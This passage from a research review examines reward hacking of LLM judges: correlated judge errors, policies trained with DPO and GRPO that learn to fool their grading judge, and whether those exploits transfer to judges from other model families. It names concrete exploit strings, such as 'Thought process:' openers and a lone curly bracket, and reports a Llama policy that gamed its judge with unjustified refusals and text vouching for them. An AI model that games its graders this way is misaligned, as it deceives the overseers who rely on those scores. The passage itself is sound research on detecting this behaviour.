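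Family explained little of the correlation between judges' errors. On MNLI, the two same-family pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, had correlations of 0.437 and 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different families. The cross-family correlations ranged from 0.161, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, to 0.603, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer choosing a held-out judge would therefore do better to measure the candidates' errors than to rely on their families.

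Two same-family pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and other data show a larger difference. On RewardBench, same-family pairs exceeded the others by 0.109. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for e-commerce, reports mean error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 judge configurations were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

To estimate how much of the correlation comes from items that are hard for every judge, Kohli grouped the MNLI items by how much the human annotators disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. Shuffling keeps each judge's error rate and the effect of this kind of difficulty, but removes any other correlation between the judges' errors. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so most of the original correlation did not come from items that people disagree on. Items that confuse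 language models but not people would still contribute to the part that shuffling removed.

Some of the recorded errors are debatable. All nine judges missed the majority label on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. But on 22 of those 51 items, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the majority label. The judges' errors were still correlated on clearer items. Where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was equivalent to 2.67 independent votes, which corresponds to a mean error correlation of about 0.30.

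### Wrong programs that three judges accept

Zhou's audit of program code is closer to training, because the judges graded another model's answers without seeing a reference solution. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, had not yet trained against any judge. It wrote programs for 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and unit tests determined whether each program was correct. Zhou repeated this three times, and each run yielded about 70 wrong programs that the judges could assess.

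Qwen3-1.7B, judging its own programs, accepted 44.5% of the wrong ones. Gemma-3-12B accepted 60.0% of these wrong programs, and Qwen3-8B accepted 25.7%. All three judges accepted the same 16.4%. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept 0.445 × 0.600 × 0.257 = 6.9%, so the actual overlap was 2.38 times as large as expected.

Zhou interprets this as a blind spot shared across families, but two of the three judges are Qwen models. Suppose the smaller Qwen judge accepted every wrong program that the larger one accepted, while Gemma's errors were independent of both. All three would then accept 0.257 × 0.600 = 15.4% of the wrong programs, which is close to the observed share and well inside its 95% interval of 12.2% to 22.0%. Such complete overlap is unlikely, but the calculation shows that the joint rate alone cannot establish that Gemma shares the Qwen judges' errors. It would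 help to know how often Gemma accepted the wrong programs that each Qwen judge accepted.

A judge from a third family would also have helped, but Zhou left Llama-3.1-8B out of the panel because it barely distinguished correct programs from wrong ones under either grading prompt.

### Leniency towards similar models

A held-out judge may also overrate a policy because the two make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine open-weight judges from four families grade free-text answers by 39 models, again without reference solutions. In a separate step, they measured how similar each judge was to each model by comparing their answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

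The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since the models most similar to a capable judge tend to be capable too. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). The judges also favored similar models from other families, so a judge from a different family than the policy may still favor it.

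Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, found no clear favouritism in a different setting. They gave seven AI agents machine-learning tasks that each contained a planted shortcut, which raises the public test score but fails on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether each run had exploited the shortcut. Each judge was from the same model family as at least one agent.

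One judge may be stricter than the other, so Prasad and colleagues first measured the difference between the two judges on agents from neither family. They then checked whether that difference changed when a judge assessed its own family. Relative to this baseline, the Claude judge reported exploitation by Claude agents 0.82 percentage points less often, and the GPT judge reported exploitation by the GPT agent 2.51 points more often. Both 95% intervals included zero.

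As a further check, GLM-5.2, from a family with no agents in the study, also judged all 1,258 runs. It reported exploitation in 59.5% of them, compared with an average of 57.1% for the original judges. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of runs and with Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.5%.

These judges had much better evidence than a reference-free judge because they saw each agent's score on the hidden data. They agreed less on a task with no learnable pattern, where one of the original judges reported exploitation in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. The small family effects are reassuring for judges with access to hidden test results, but they do not contradict Goel and colleagues' findings on judges that must assess correctness unaided.

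### Where shared errors may come from

Language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, so they may pick up the same misconceptions. The evidence for this is indirect. Kim and colleagues' regressions include developer, architecture, size and accuracy but not training data. Goel and colleagues report from a preliminary analysis that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer, may not be enough to diversify errors, as one would expect if errors depended more on data than on architecture. They also found that errors converged more strongly among instruction-tuned models, which suggests that training after the web-text stage contributes too.

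That later training can use another model's outputs, and Li and colleagues' experiment on preference leakage showed that judges can favor models related to them in this way. Some pairs of models agree so closely that they seem likely to share an origin. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Nobody has measured how much of the average correlation between families comes from training on other models' outputs.

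In *RoPoLL* (2026), the mean correlation between the 13 judges was 0.49 on two datasets with human labels and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels. The paper attributes the difference to judges having trained on similar grading criteria. If the correlations are between errors, however, noise in GPT-4's labels could also have raised the UltraFeedback figure.

A third explanation is that judges share a preference for text that looks convincing. Zhou assumes this in the argument about voting rules. In the code audit, Zhou describes accepted programs that were cleanly structured but wrong. This fits the explanation, but a direct test would vary the programs' style while keeping their correctness fixed. The judges' stylistic preferences also differ. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) reports that weaknesses vary between judges and that exploits do not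 readily carry over.

Fluency cannot explain all shared errors, because Kohli's judges also shared errors on MNLI, where they classified pairs of sentences instead of grading model-written answers. The judges had a common tendency to see contradictions, which was the wrong label in 26 of the 51 cases that all nine missed. When the judges were asked to reason step by step before answering, the mean correlation between their errors rose from 0.391 to 0.456.

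None of these studies can separate the causes. Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

### From average correlation to exploitable errors

Afrin and Shihab cite a result by Chen (2026) that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models fail on the same item. Suppose judges A and B each accept half of the wrong answers, independently of each other. If judge C accepts a wrong answer exactly when A and B agree, no two judges are correlated, yet 25% of the wrong answers are accepted by all three. If C instead accepts exactly when A and B disagree, there is still no correlation between any two judges, but all three never accept the same wrong answer.

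Counting joint failures directly, as Kohli and Zhou did, avoids this problem but still describes only the answers that the models happened to receive. In Zhou's audit, about 37% of the wrong programs that Qwen3-1.7B accepted also passed the other two judges. If training against Qwen3-1.7B eliminated the wrong programs that it rejected and kept the others in their original proportions, the share of wrong programs that all three judges accept would rise from 16.4% to about 37%. But training could change those proportions. The share could fall towards zero if the policy learned to repeat an error that only Qwen3-1.7B accepts, or approach 100% if it learned one that all three accept.

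## Training against one judge where answers can be checked

Zhou and Wang each trained small policies against one judge on school mathematics, then had judges from other families grade the answers. Exploits learned against Qwen judges worked well on a Gemma judge but much less well on Llama judges.

### Self-play against a Qwen judge

In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, answered grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and judged its own answers. It gave only brief working with each final answer, which kept its accuracy near 20%.

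Self-play with DPO ran for two rounds of 128 training questions each, with about 1,000 answers in total. The judge scored the correctness of each answer's final result from 0 to 1 and accepted answers that scored 0.5 or above.

During training, the share of answers to the 1,319 test questions that the judge marked correct rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers). The share that were actually correct barely changed, from 20.9% to 20.2%.

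Since the same model wrote and judged the answers, the judge could have become more lenient. To check this, Zhou froze the original model and had it judge answers to 128 test questions, written before and after training. Its FPR was 0.65 on the earlier answers and 0.89 on the later ones, so the answers themselves had changed. The later wrong answers that fooled it were shorter on average than the earlier ones that did, and were cleanly structured, with errors in the arithmetic.

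The judge–truth gap was similar for policies from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, ranging from 0.53 to 0.64. It shrank to 0.09–0.13 when Zhou let the policies reason at length, which raised their starting accuracy to 76–88%. But the judge remained unreliable, and in one of these runs it still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

### Other judges score the same answers

Zhou then had four other judges re-score the 4-billion-parameter policy's test answers. The table uses seed 0, which showed the weakest effect. The last two columns are calculated from Zhou's figures for FPR and discrimination.

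| Judge | FPR before → after | Fooled fraction | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 0.651 → 0.906 | 0.73 | 0.964 → 0.965 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 → 0.833 | 0.60 | 0.945 → 0.935 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 → 0.766 | 0.46 | 0.946 → 0.931 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 → 0.918 | 0.65 | 0.971 → 0.969 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.568 | 0.17 | 0.750 → 0.650 |

Gemma's fooled fraction is close to the training judge's and higher than Qwen3-14B's, so using a judge from a different developer gave no protection here. However, Gemma already accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training, which inflates its fooled fraction. Training increased the number of wrong answers accepted per hundred by 15 for Gemma, 20 for Qwen3-14B and 25 for the training judge.

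Llama's discrimination fell from 0.270 to 0.082, but less than half of that fall is transfer. Llama accepted more wrong answers, which is transfer and accounts for 0.088 of the fall. The other 0.100 came from rejecting more correct answers, which is not transfer. The rejections suggest that self-play changed how the policy presented its answers in a way that lowered Llama's scores even when the answers were right. There were only about 270 correct answers, so the drop in their acceptance is about two and a half standard errors.

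This difference would matter to someone who saw only the pass rates. With accuracy near 20%, Llama's pass rate would have risen from about 0.54 to 0.58 while the training judge's rose from 0.72 to 0.92. Gemma's would have risen from 0.81 to 0.93, which looks like moderate confirmation that the policy had improved.

Zhou also counted 581 wrong answers that the Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama judges all accepted after self-play. Of these, 255 were new, and for 117 of those, none of the three judges had accepted the policy's answer before training. Zhou takes this as evidence that self-play created the shared blind spot. Some of the 255 must be ordinary turnover, though, because the policy writes new answers each time. The judges' joint FPR before training implies about 457 such answers, so roughly 130 must have dropped out while the 255 came in. Sampling the untrained policy twice would show how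 much turnover to expect without training.

### Controls and a Gemma policy

To test whether DPO alone could inflate the scores, Zhou repeated the training with the answer key in place of the judge. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy moved by less than 0.01. When the judge provided the reward, its pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

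In another variant, a Qwen policy trained directly against a Llama judge, and the final judge–truth gap was 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.09 over three seeds. The figures in the table imply that Llama's gap was already 0.33 before any training and reached 0.38 after self-play against Qwen. The comparison is rough because these two gaps come from the full test set and the 0.40 comes from a sample of 128 questions. It still suggests that Zhou's recipe had rather little effect on this Llama judge, even when the policy trained against it. Llama's low fooled fraction may therefore reflect the recipe as much as differences between the families' errors.

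Zhou also reversed the experiment, using Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, and re-scored the answers from three seeds with Qwen3-4B. Each seed used 256 test questions.

| Seed | Gemma judge's pass rate | Accuracy | Qwen judge's FPR | Qwen's fooled fraction (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.652 → 0.813 | 0.242 → 0.234 | 0.345 → 0.617 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.656 → 0.863 | 0.242 → 0.234 | 0.345 → 0.638 | 0.45 |
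| 2 | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.242 → 0.230 | 0.345 → 0.310 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.652 → 0.816 | 0.242 → 0.254 | not re-scored | |
| 4 | 0.652 → 0.641 | 0.242 → 0.242 | not re-scored | |

In three of the five seeds, the policy learned to exploit the Gemma judge, whose FPR rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. Qwen re-scored two of these runs, and its FPR also rose steeply. Qwen's FPR did not rise on seed 2, where the policy went through the same training without learning to exploit Gemma. This is the clearest evidence of transfer between families in either study, because seed 2 shows that training alone did not make the answers more acceptable to Qwen. But this compares only two runs that exploited Gemma with one that did not, with about 196 wrong answers in each.

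The Gemma policy seems to have found a different exploit from the Qwen policy. Its answers became longer, and in the three seeds where it exploited the judge, the share cut off by the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. The other two seeds stayed at 12% and 23%. Both judges may have been accepting long solutions that never reached an answer. Wang found that two other Qwen judges accepted 97% and 88% of the wrong answers that were cut off. If this explains the transfer, a simple rule that rejects unfinished answers would remove much of it.

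### Why best-of-N selection does not settle the question

Zhou's best-of-N experiment with program code, described in the first section, shows that a little search is enough to exploit a judge. When Qwen3-1.7B judged one program per problem, the pass rate it gave was 20 points above the unit-test pass rate. When it chose among 16 programs, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap was 38 points when Qwen3-8B chose from the same pool.

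Such gaps can arise even if no exploit transfers, because each judge selects its own program. Suppose all 16 programs for a problem are wrong, the Qwen judge accepts only programs 1 and 2, and the Gemma judge accepts only programs 15 and 16. Each judge then selects a wrong program that it accepts, so each has the largest possible gap, but neither would accept the other's selection. The gaps would be just as large if both judges accepted the same two programs.

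The experiment is more informative about the effect of prompts. Under a strict grading prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's choices looked 11 points worse than they actually were, while under a lenient one they looked 72 points better. The programs were identical under both prompts, so a judge's apparent resistance to exploitation can come largely from the wording of its instructions.

### Reinforcement learning against frozen judges

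Wang used the same mathematics problems with GRPO and kept the judges separate from the policies. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After first learning to write worked solutions from 2,000 examples, they started at 33% and 61% accuracy. Each trained against one frozen judge for 150 to 250 steps, with 64 answers per step, so even the shortest run used over nine times as many answers as Zhou's self-play.

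Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four seeds each. The table gives the training judge's average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150, when most runs had levelled off.

| Training judge | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.975 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.816 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.374 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | – | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.834 | 0.802 |
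| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.673 | – |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.989 | – |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.853 | – |

Every judge was exploitable, but to very different degrees. Among the judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the fooled fraction ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less. Wang measured this ability as the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Its rank correlation with the fooled fraction was −0.69. The 95% interval, from −0.94 to −0.14, is probably too narrow because the combinations share policies and judges.

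No combination raised accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 points on average. Accuracy fell sharply under the weakest judges. The smaller policy's accuracy dropped from 33% to 9% when it trained against Qwen2.5-1.5B, and to 2% when it trained against OLMo-2-1B.

In the re-scoring results from the first section, by contrast, policies trained against Qwen2.5-1.5B fooled that judge almost completely. When Llama-3.2-3B re-scored the answers that had fooled it, the fooled fractions were only 0.05 and −0.18.

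Before training, Llama accepted 45% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 54% of the larger one's. If those are the baselines for the fooled fraction, a value near zero means that Llama still accepted nearly half of the answers that exploited Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training had taught the policies to fool Qwen2.5-1.5B without making their errors much more or less acceptable to Llama.

Exploits learned against the larger Qwen judges transferred somewhat better, with fooled fractions from 0.07 to 0.36. The kinds of error don't strongly support the obvious explanation, that an answer that gets past a better judge is more convincing in general. Simple arithmetic slips were about as common in the answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge (10 of 40) as in those that fooled the 3B judge (12 of 40) and the 7B judge (9 of 40). An AI agent classified 220 answers that had fooled a judge. The most common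 fault was a wrong plan, such as a missing step, and nearly all the answers were fluent solutions of ordinary length.

Mislabelled answers could account for part of the difference. In the check of accepted "wrong" answers described in the first section, 12 of the 50 from the larger policy under the 7B judge were correct. If the same share of the re-scored answers is correct, and Llama accepts 80% of correct answers and 54% of wrong ones, mislabelling would produce a fooled fraction of about 0.14 even if no exploit transferred. Wang gives no intervals for the re-scoring results, so it's hard to say how much of the remainder is real.

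Wang designed each stage of the study and directed Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, which ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript. Wang reports checking the figures and reading all the answer samples. Every stage had written specifications before its runs began, and the paper lists departures from them. This documentation makes the main results easier to trust than those of an undocumented analysis, but the study is still a single-author preprint.

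### Which exploit a policy finds

A judge usually has many weaknesses, and only some of them are shared with other judges. Whether an exploit transfers therefore depends on which weakness the policy comes to use. Lyu and colleagues studied this choice with judges that compare an answer with the correct one. They proposed that a policy will first exploit the pattern with the highest *exposure*:

exposure = answers per step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it.

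Exposure is the expected number of rewarded examples of a pattern per training step at the start of training. With 256 answers per step, one policy produced a lone curly bracket 2.46% of the time, and the judge accepted it on 69% of problems, for an exposure of about 4.3. The same policy wrote only the words "Thought process:" 0.66% of the time, and the judge accepted them on 86% of problems, for an exposure of about 1.5. The policy exploited the bracket first, even though the judge accepted "Thought process:" more often.

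Such answers are normally too rare for a small policy to discover. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, matched any of the 14 patterns studied. So Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns in a fine-tuning set at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They rotated the rates across three starting policies so every pattern appeared at every rate. This let them distinguish the effects of the policy's habits from those of the judge's weaknesses.

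Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. The first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in six and the highest production rate in two. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, chosen so that predictions based on exposure and on one of its two factors would differ about which pattern would be exploited first. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs.

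Exploitation appeared only on hard problems. In a GRPO group of eight where the judge accepts a share q, an accepted answer receives the advantage

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of answers on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage of roughly 1.8 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. A policy that is usually right gains less from each accepted exploit because its correct answers earn the same reward.

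Lyu and colleagues did not re-score trained policies with other judges. But when an exploit is a fixed string, the rate at which a second judge accepts that string predicts whether the exploit will transfer. In two of their runs, policies trained against Qwen2.5-7B exploited the bracket first and had switched to "Thought process:" by step 300. The newer Qwen3.6-35B accepted the bracket on 84.7% of problems but "Thought process:" on only 3.2%. As an auditor, it would probably have missed the early exploit and caught the later one, even though the policy, training judge and auditor stayed the same throughout each run.

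*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that collapsed during ordinary training against Qwen2.5-72B and wrote only openers of this kind, with no solution after them. The researchers then tested the same strings on other judges, including some from other model families, again with the correct answer in view. The table shows how often, in percent, each judge accepted the strings on questions from several subjects.

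| Judge | "Thought process:" | "Solution" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (training judge) | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-o1 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The exploit would have passed a large Llama judge about as easily as the Qwen judge used in training. A smaller Qwen judge would have rejected it most of the time, and Claude and o1 would have rejected it nearly every time. A judge's developer or model name alone doesn't reliably predict these differences. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B accepts "Thought process:" on 86% of problems, compared with 12% in Zhao and colleagues' table. The two teams used different problems and grading prompts.

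Other work also suggests that the policy's starting habits matter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with faulty graders, concludes that a policy can exploit a systematic error only if it can produce whatever triggers that error. In one experiment it cites, six models learned from examples of which 1.2% contained exploits. Two of them, both Qwen models, began exploiting within 100 training steps, while the others, including Llama-3.1-8B, rarely or never did. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) varied how many problems share the same wrongly accepted answer while holding the false positive rate constant. It recommends checking whether a model already gives the accepted wrong answers across problems.

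Two policies trained against the same judge may therefore learn exploits that transfer differently. The exposure measure has not been tried on fluent wrong solutions like those in Zhou's and Wang's experiments. Such solutions are much harder to sort into patterns and count.

### Reconciling the two transfer results

The next table puts the re-scoring results side by side. The fooled fractions for Zhou are arithmetic from the published error rates.

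| Study | Training judge | Its fooled fraction | Re-scoring judge | Its fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | Gemma-3-12B | 0.65 |
| Zhou | Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 |
| Zhou | Gemma-3-12B (exploiting seeds) | 0.46 to 0.61 | Qwen3-4B | 0.42 and 0.45 |
| Wang | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.97 to 0.98 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.05 and −0.18 |
| Wang | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B | 0.37 to 0.82 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.07 to 0.36 |

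The studies' results agree more than their summaries suggest. Zhou describes a blind spot shared across families, while Wang describes exploits that transfer little or only in part. But both tested transfer from a Qwen judge to a Llama judge, and there Zhou's 0.17 falls within Wang's range. Zhou's strong transfer was between Qwen and Gemma, in both directions, and Wang did not re-score with a Gemma judge.

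This could mean that Qwen and Gemma share more errors with each other than either does with Llama, but the difference may instead come from the thresholds. Zhou used a cutoff of 0.5 for every judge, and Gemma accepted 97% of correct answers while Llama accepted 75%. Wang set each training judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% at the start. A stricter cutoff for Gemma would have lowered its FPR before and after training, but we can't tell from the published rates whether its fooled fraction would have gone up or down. Comparing the judges at the same acceptance rate for correct answers would help separate the two explanations.

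The format of the answers may matter too. Zhou's policies gave a brief trace, which left a judge little to check except whether the result looked reasonable. Wang's policies wrote out their steps, so a second judge had more chances to detect an error that the training judge had missed.

The amount and kind of training also differ. DPO on about 1,000 answers may teach a policy only broad differences between accepted and rejected answers, and other judges could respond to those too. GRPO on thousands of answers gives a policy more opportunity to find errors peculiar to its own judge. This could explain why Qwen2.5-1.5B was almost completely exploited with almost no transfer, but that judge was also weak and had many errors of its own, which could also explain the result. Re-scoring a single run at several points during training would show whether transfer declines as the policy exploits its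 own judge more.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time. All of their transfer results come from GSM8K and policies with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, and most use two to four seeds per condition.

Exploitation of a single judge also occurs with larger models and harder mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, on problems like those in a competition for strong high-school students. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from below 67% to a peak of about 73%, compared with 77% when the answer key supplied the reward. It then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. Exploitation started sooner when the judge was weaker.

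The early gains would make transfer harder to detect at this scale. The small models' accuracy hardly improved, so almost any rise in a second judge's pass rate was suspicious. Here the policy really does improve at first, so a competent second judge's pass rate should also rise, and that rise would hide an exploit that had begun to transfer. Kenton and colleagues used Gemini models as both policy and judge, so their results don't show whether a judge from another family would have detected the later decline.

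## Training against one judge on open-ended tasks

On open-ended tasks such as essays and medical advice, researchers usually check the training judge against stronger judges instead of an answer key. In some of these experiments, the exploits failed against a stronger judge, but in others they fooled a much larger model and the judge of a public benchmark.

### Exploits that stayed and exploits that spread

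Liu and colleagues trained their Qwen3 judges, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 examples of gpt-oss-120b's grading. Some judges gave a grade directly, while others, called reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. Liu and colleagues trained the reasoning judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its grades, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for grades close to gpt-oss-120b's.

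Three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) then trained against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. gpt-oss-120b re-scored their answers to 1,000 held-out requests during training but never supplied the reward.

Most policies eventually earned close to the maximum grade of 9 from their training judge, whichever kind it was. The scores gpt-oss-120b gave them depended heavily on the kind of training judge. When that judge graded directly, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose at first and then fell, so the exploits did not transfer. Larger training judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy didn't help either.

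When policies were trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The Llama policy raised its scores by making the unjustified refusals mentioned earlier and adding text vouching for them. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its outputs and found this strategy throughout. They rewrote the grading prompt several times, and even tried rules aimed at this behaviour, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

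The late jump also matters for audits, because runs that ended at step 600 would probably have shown modest progress under both judges and no sign of the later exploit.

### Copied reasoning predicted transfer better than agreement did

Liu and colleagues varied what the judges learned from gpt-oss-120b. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers, as Krippendorff's alpha times 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

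| Training judge | What it learned from | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, direct grades | Grades | 87.82 | Early rise, then a fall |
| Qwen3-14B, direct grades with a rubric | Grades and rubrics | 89.72 | Similar |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Grades | 85.10 | Similar |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Grades | 85.99 | Similar |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Grades and medium-length reasoning | 85.99 | Mixed, lower on average than with long reasoning |
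| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Grades and long reasoning | 85.94 | Rise to a high level |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Grades and long reasoning | 89.34 | Rise to a high level |

The two 4B judges provide the cleanest comparison because they started from the same model, learned from the same grader and agreed with it almost equally often (85.10 and 85.94). Exploits learned against the judge that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also fooled gpt-oss-120b, but those learned against the other judge did not.

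Agreement with gpt-oss-120b can't explain this difference. Both 14B judges agreed with it more than the 4B judge that had copied its reasoning did, yet the exploits learned against them did not carry over. A judge's performance on ordinary answers poorly predicts what training against it will produce. *Checking the Checkers* cites another example, a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies.

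In this experiment, sharing labels with the held-out judge was not enough to make exploits transfer. A judge that has learned how gpt-oss-120b argues for a grade may accept the same bad arguments. If it has learned only the grades, it may arrive at them in a different way and have different weaknesses.

Scores from gpt-oss-120b still fell for policies trained against a 1.7B judge that had imitated the reasoning. They also fell for policies trained against an 8B judge that had learned from very short reasoning, which averaged 43 tokens (words or word pieces) compared with 982 for the long version.

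Alternatively, judges that reason at length may be harder to fool, so that only a powerful exploit gets past them, and such an exploit would fool many other judges regardless of ancestry. Exploits should transfer mostly to gpt-oss-120b and its relatives if ancestry is the main cause, but should also fool Claude or Gemini judges if the main cause is the strength of the exploit. Liu and colleagues' results under gpt-oss-120b fit both explanations.

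They also trained policies against the original Qwen3-4B, which had learned nothing from gpt-oss-120b in the experiment. Scores from Qwen3-4B rose quickly, while scores from gpt-oss-120b improved only to a limited extent. This is the closest their study comes to testing unrelated judges, and the exploits mostly worked only on the judge used in training. But the original Qwen3-4B was also a weaker judge for this task than the fine-tuned version, so the result doesn't settle whether a policy that fools one judge also fools an unrelated one.

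### GPT-4.1 is only partly unrelated

Liu and colleagues tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with 250 creative-writing requests and 500 "hard prompts", which include software engineering and mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from a baseline model. The table gives the scores in percent, adjusted for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
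|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a 4B judge that grades single answers | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against an 8B judge that compares two answers | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

On creative writing, both trained policies scored higher than GPT-4.1, which was the judge. The score of 39.1 on hard prompts probably doesn't show a failure to transfer, because the baseline there was o3-mini instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and many models scored much lower than they did on creative writing. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached only 8.2 on hard prompts. The benchmark results don't include the untrained 8B policy, so the exact gain from training is unknown, but it must have been large.

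For hard prompts, the benchmark instructs the judge to write its own answer before assessing the others. This may have helped GPT-4.1 against the policy that scored 39.1, but it did not prevent another policy from scoring 86.2. That policy had trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, as Arena-Hard's judge does. Its training judge was also twice as large, so we can't tell how much the matching format contributed.

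The Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B policies didn't reach comparable Arena-Hard scores. Liu and colleagues suspect that differences between the starting models explain this. That would fit Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy's habits influence which exploit it finds. The benchmark scores therefore show that a strongly transferable exploit is possible, but not that training against such judges usually produces one.

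Unlike gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4.1 did not grade any of the judges' training data. It also followed different instructions and compared answers instead of grading them one at a time. But both are OpenAI models, so exploits that fool both could rely on weaknesses that OpenAI's models share.

Scores from Gemini 2.5, which Arena-Hard offers as an alternative default judge, would have shown whether the exploit also worked outside OpenAI's models. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its clearer version numbers made results more reproducible. It would also help to know how GPT-4.1 scores policies trained against the judges that had learned only the grades. If those policies fooled GPT-4.1 but not gpt-oss-120b, copied reasoning would be a less convincing explanation for transfer.

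*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides some other evidence of gains under new judges. It reports that a text generator trained on scores from Cohere's Command R+ also raised scores from judges not used in its training.

### Rubric training checked by three families

A rubric lists criteria for grading an answer to an open-ended task, such as whether a medical answer mentions a particular warning sign. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in one pair of runs and gpt-oss-120b in the other.

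GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect the training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge had started crediting since the last check. They measured the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel judges rejected.

| Training judge | New credits rejected by the whole panel, medical | Same, science |
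|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

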